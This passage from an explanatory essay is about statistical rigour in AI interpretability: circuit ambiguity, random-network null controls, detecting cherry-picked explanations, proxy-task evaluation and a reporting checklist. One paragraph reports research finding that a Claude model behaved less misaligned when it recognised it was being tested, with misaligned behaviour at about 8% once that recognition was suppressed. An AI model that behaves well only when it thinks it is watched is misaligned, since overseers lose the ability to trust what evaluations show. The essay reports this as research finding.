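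More prompts don't always justify the word "the" in "the circuit". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates this with a tiny model. The input X is 0 or 1, two components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either A or B is 1. To test a circuit, set every component outside it to 0:

- With only A in the circuit, the output equals X, as in the full model.
- With only B in the circuit, the output also equals X.
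- With both in the circuit, the output equals X again.

All three circuits are perfectly faithful on every possible input, so no additional prompt can separate them. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves two candidates. A different intervention, setting A to 1 while X is 0, does separate them. The full model outputs 1, but the circuit that contains only B outputs 0. Until someone runs such a test, the accurate report is that either path is sufficient.

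### Explanations of random networks

The title of that paper refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

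*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has the same problem, because its methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing, so any explanation of what they learned must be false. The paper cites earlier findings of this kind for saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders (networks that split activations into features), circuit discovery and causal abstraction (matching a network's activations to the variables of a simpler model).

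Its own experiments concern probes. In one, researchers trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing. They then gave BERT random weights 100 times and trained new probes each time. Probe performance on the trained model was not statistically distinguishable from performance on these random versions at any layer. Random weights still give different words different vectors, so a probe can presumably guess the sentiment from which words occur.

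The test itself is simple. If the researcher analyses B random networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, none of which matches the real one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The comparison measures how much the trained layers add, so a trained layer can fail it and still contain the information. In a second experiment, probes identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, and only BERT's middle layers beat the random versions. The other layers also contain much of this information, but it was already available in the input words.

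Besides randomising all the weights, the paper suggests randomising only some layers, rotating the activations at random, shuffling the labels, or using a checkpoint from partway through training. Each comparison answers a different question, and the paper recommends that researchers say which one they used.

A fully random network is an awkward comparison for a circuit because its average logit difference on IOI would be close to zero, which makes faithfulness unstable. Random circuits of the same size in the trained model would be more informative, like the random features that Birardi and Paulo used in their swaps. If a circuit beats random circuits on one template, its result there is unlikely to be luck, but neither control tests whether the result holds beyond that template.

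### Why readers can't detect selection afterwards

Null controls don't reveal whether a researcher published only the most convenient examples. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, studied whether an outside auditor could detect this. Counterfactual explanations tell a person how their details would have to change for a model to reach another decision. They are a different kind of explanation, produced without looking inside the model.

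In their example, a bank refuses Alice a loan. Bob, who runs the model, tells her that she would have been accepted with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She would also have been accepted if she had been a man. Bob's stated policy is to give the explanation with the fewest changes, which would be the second one, but he withholds it.

Hinns and colleagues imitated Bob on a standard income dataset. They generated ten explanations per person and claimed to choose the one with the fewest changes, but secretly avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor who checked every choice against the stated rule would have found no violations among the first ten people and eight among the first 100.

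Detection is harder still if the auditor doesn't know which random seeds the provider used. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs. In each pair, one run could change any detail and the other avoided the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average. Ordinary variation between runs was often larger than the effect of the selection.

A provider can also look at the results first and then announce a criterion that favours the preferred explanation. Hinns and colleagues therefore trust rules fixed beforehand, such as a declared set of seeds, more than trying to detect selective reporting afterwards. They stress that reproducing a published result doesn't reveal which runs the provider left out.

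Their experiments used models of tabular data, so we can't infer anything about attribution graphs from the detection rates. But the problem with omitted runs applies directly to them. If a researcher traces 40 prompts and publishes the five clearest graphs, anyone with the same model and software can reproduce those five exactly and still not learn about the other 35.

A rule fixed in advance limits this freedom, although a date on a plan can't prove that nobody ran the prompts earlier. If the model is open and the rule generates prompts, other researchers can run a better check by drawing new prompts from the rule after publication, which a fixed list of prompts doesn't allow.

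### Judging interpretability by its usefulness

Much of this may matter less if the findings are useful. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team now measures its progress on proxy tasks, objective tasks that stand in for a larger goal (in their case, that advanced AI turns out well). A proxy is good if success on it would make the researchers believe they were closer to that goal.

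One of their examples is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. This result was useful even without a complete account of how the model recognises a test.

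Nanda and colleagues also describe their own mistake. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them mainly by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations with few features. They learned more from proxy tasks. For instance, they had expected classifiers built on these features to work better on unfamiliar kinds of data, but this was largely false.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if it carries over beyond the proxy. A method might succeed on the proxy for a reason that doesn't apply to the real goal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a test of usefulness also needs a null comparison and an estimate of uncertainty.

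The autoencoder example supports both sides. As Nanda and colleagues would predict, a practical task exposed a weakness that the internal measures had missed. But the weakness appeared when the classifiers were tested on new data, which is what critics of the pragmatic view ask for. That view works well against causal overclaiming, since a team can report that an intervention changed the test result without claiming to have found the mechanism. It doesn't solve the problem of scope, because an intervention that works on 50 hand-picked prompts may not be useful on others.

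### What to report

The list below combines proposals from several papers with inferences from their results. The example entries use the invented IOI study from the discussion of prompt families.

| Item | Example entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Sentences that introduce two people by first name and repeat one as the subject | Proposed in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* |
| Selection rule | Six actions, four templates each, names drawn at random; fixed before tracing | Inferred from Hinns and colleagues' advice on seeds |
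| Number tried and discarded | 31 templates written, 7 dropped because readers disagreed about the missing name | Inferred |
| Templates and prompts | 24 templates with 36 prompts each | Separate counts inferred |
| Model and version | GPT-2 Small, with the exact checkpoint | Joshi and colleagues name the model in their example; exact version inferred |
| Summary with spread | Mean faithfulness 0.91 on the 15 templates used to find the circuit, range 0.82–0.97 | Uncertainty proposed in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*; range by template inferred |
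| Held-out result | 0.90 on five new wordings, 0.40 on four templates for a new action | Inferred |
| Failures | The model is wrong on 40% of selling prompts; the circuit fails on "showing" | Inferred |
| Null control | The best of 100 random circuits of the same size scores 0.12 | Null proposed in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*; random circuits inferred |
| Scope sentence | "This applies to GPT-2 Small and the five actions used to find the circuit, and not to showing" | Proposed by Joshi and colleagues |

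More general advice supports some of the inferred items. In *Rigor in AI*, Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) warn that researchers tend to leave out negative results and pick unusually compelling examples. They recommend breaking results down by group, because an average can hide where a system fails, and considering whether findings carry over to other settings. Reporting failures and results on held-out templates applies this advice to circuits.

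Of the items a report should contain, papers are most likely to omit the number of attempts that were discarded. Hinns and colleagues explain why readers can't reconstruct this number but don't ask papers to report it. Lindsey and colleagues set a useful precedent by estimating that their method gave insight on about a quarter of prompts. An exact count would be better, and it should cover every stage at which the researcher had a choice, including templates dropped before tracing, graphs that nobody could interpret, and abandoned settings.

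A standard error reported alone is easy to misread as the spread of individual results. Olteanu and colleagues distinguish how precisely a study has estimated an average from how much individual results vary around it, and warn that reporting only the first can make a finding seem more important than it is. Suppose a circuit has a mean faithfulness of 0.80 on 100 templates, with a standard deviation of 0.30. The standard error is 0.30 / √100 = 0.03. A reader who sees "0.80 ± 0.03" may conclude that the circuit works on nearly every template, although many could score below 0.5. A report should give the standard error, calculated from templates rather than prompts, alongside the range or the individual scores. A bootstrap can also show how much the circuit itself varies.

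### One claim at three strengths

The claim "Language models find a state's capital by first identifying the state" covers all language models and every way of asking, and "by" suggests that they use no other method. The evidence described earlier supports narrower versions.

For one prompt, a researcher could write:

> Replacing features for Texas with features for California changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" from Austin to Sacramento.

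This is a claim about an intervention, and Lindsey and colleagues' experiment fully supports it. The claim is consistent with the shortcut they found between Dallas and Austin.

For one prompt family, Patel and colleagues' results support this version:

In Gemma-2-2B, a group of features for the correct state or country appeared in 97 of 100 attribution graphs for prompts that shared the same wording. Suppressing these groups lowered the probability of the correct answer.

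The claim now covers many places, but still only one wording and one model.

For several families and models, the sentence might read as follows (the numbers are invented):

> In each of four models from three developers, replacing one state's features with another's changed the answer to the new state's capital on at least 70% of prompts in each of 20 held-out templates.

Birardi and Paulo's swaps between states used one model and one wording, so they would not support this version. A study that did support it would be evidence about four models, and extending the claim to "language models" in general would still be an extrapolation.

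These sentences are clumsy, and an abstract may need something shorter. Researchers can define a verb once, for example by stating that a model "uses" a feature on a prompt if suppressing the feature lowers the probability of the correct answer by at least a stated amount. They can then write "Gemma-2-2B uses features for the intermediate state on most of the prompts tested". Readers can check this claim against the definition, and the wording still limits it to the tested prompts.

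### What an exploratory paper can leave out

Much of the list would be excessive for a paper that explores a new behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its statistical framework because such work is meant to generate hypotheses. Olteanu and colleagues likewise note that preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before a study, is required for testing hypotheses but not for generating them. Joshi and colleagues say that their checklist should not discourage exploration.

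An exploratory paper should give the exact prompts and model, explain how the researcher chose them, report how many other prompts they tried, and limit its claim to what they tested. This takes only a few sentences, but the researcher should keep a log from the first prompt, because the count is hard to recover later. The paper doesn't need a prompt family, a defined population, a selection rule fixed in advance, held-out templates, null controls or an estimate of spread.
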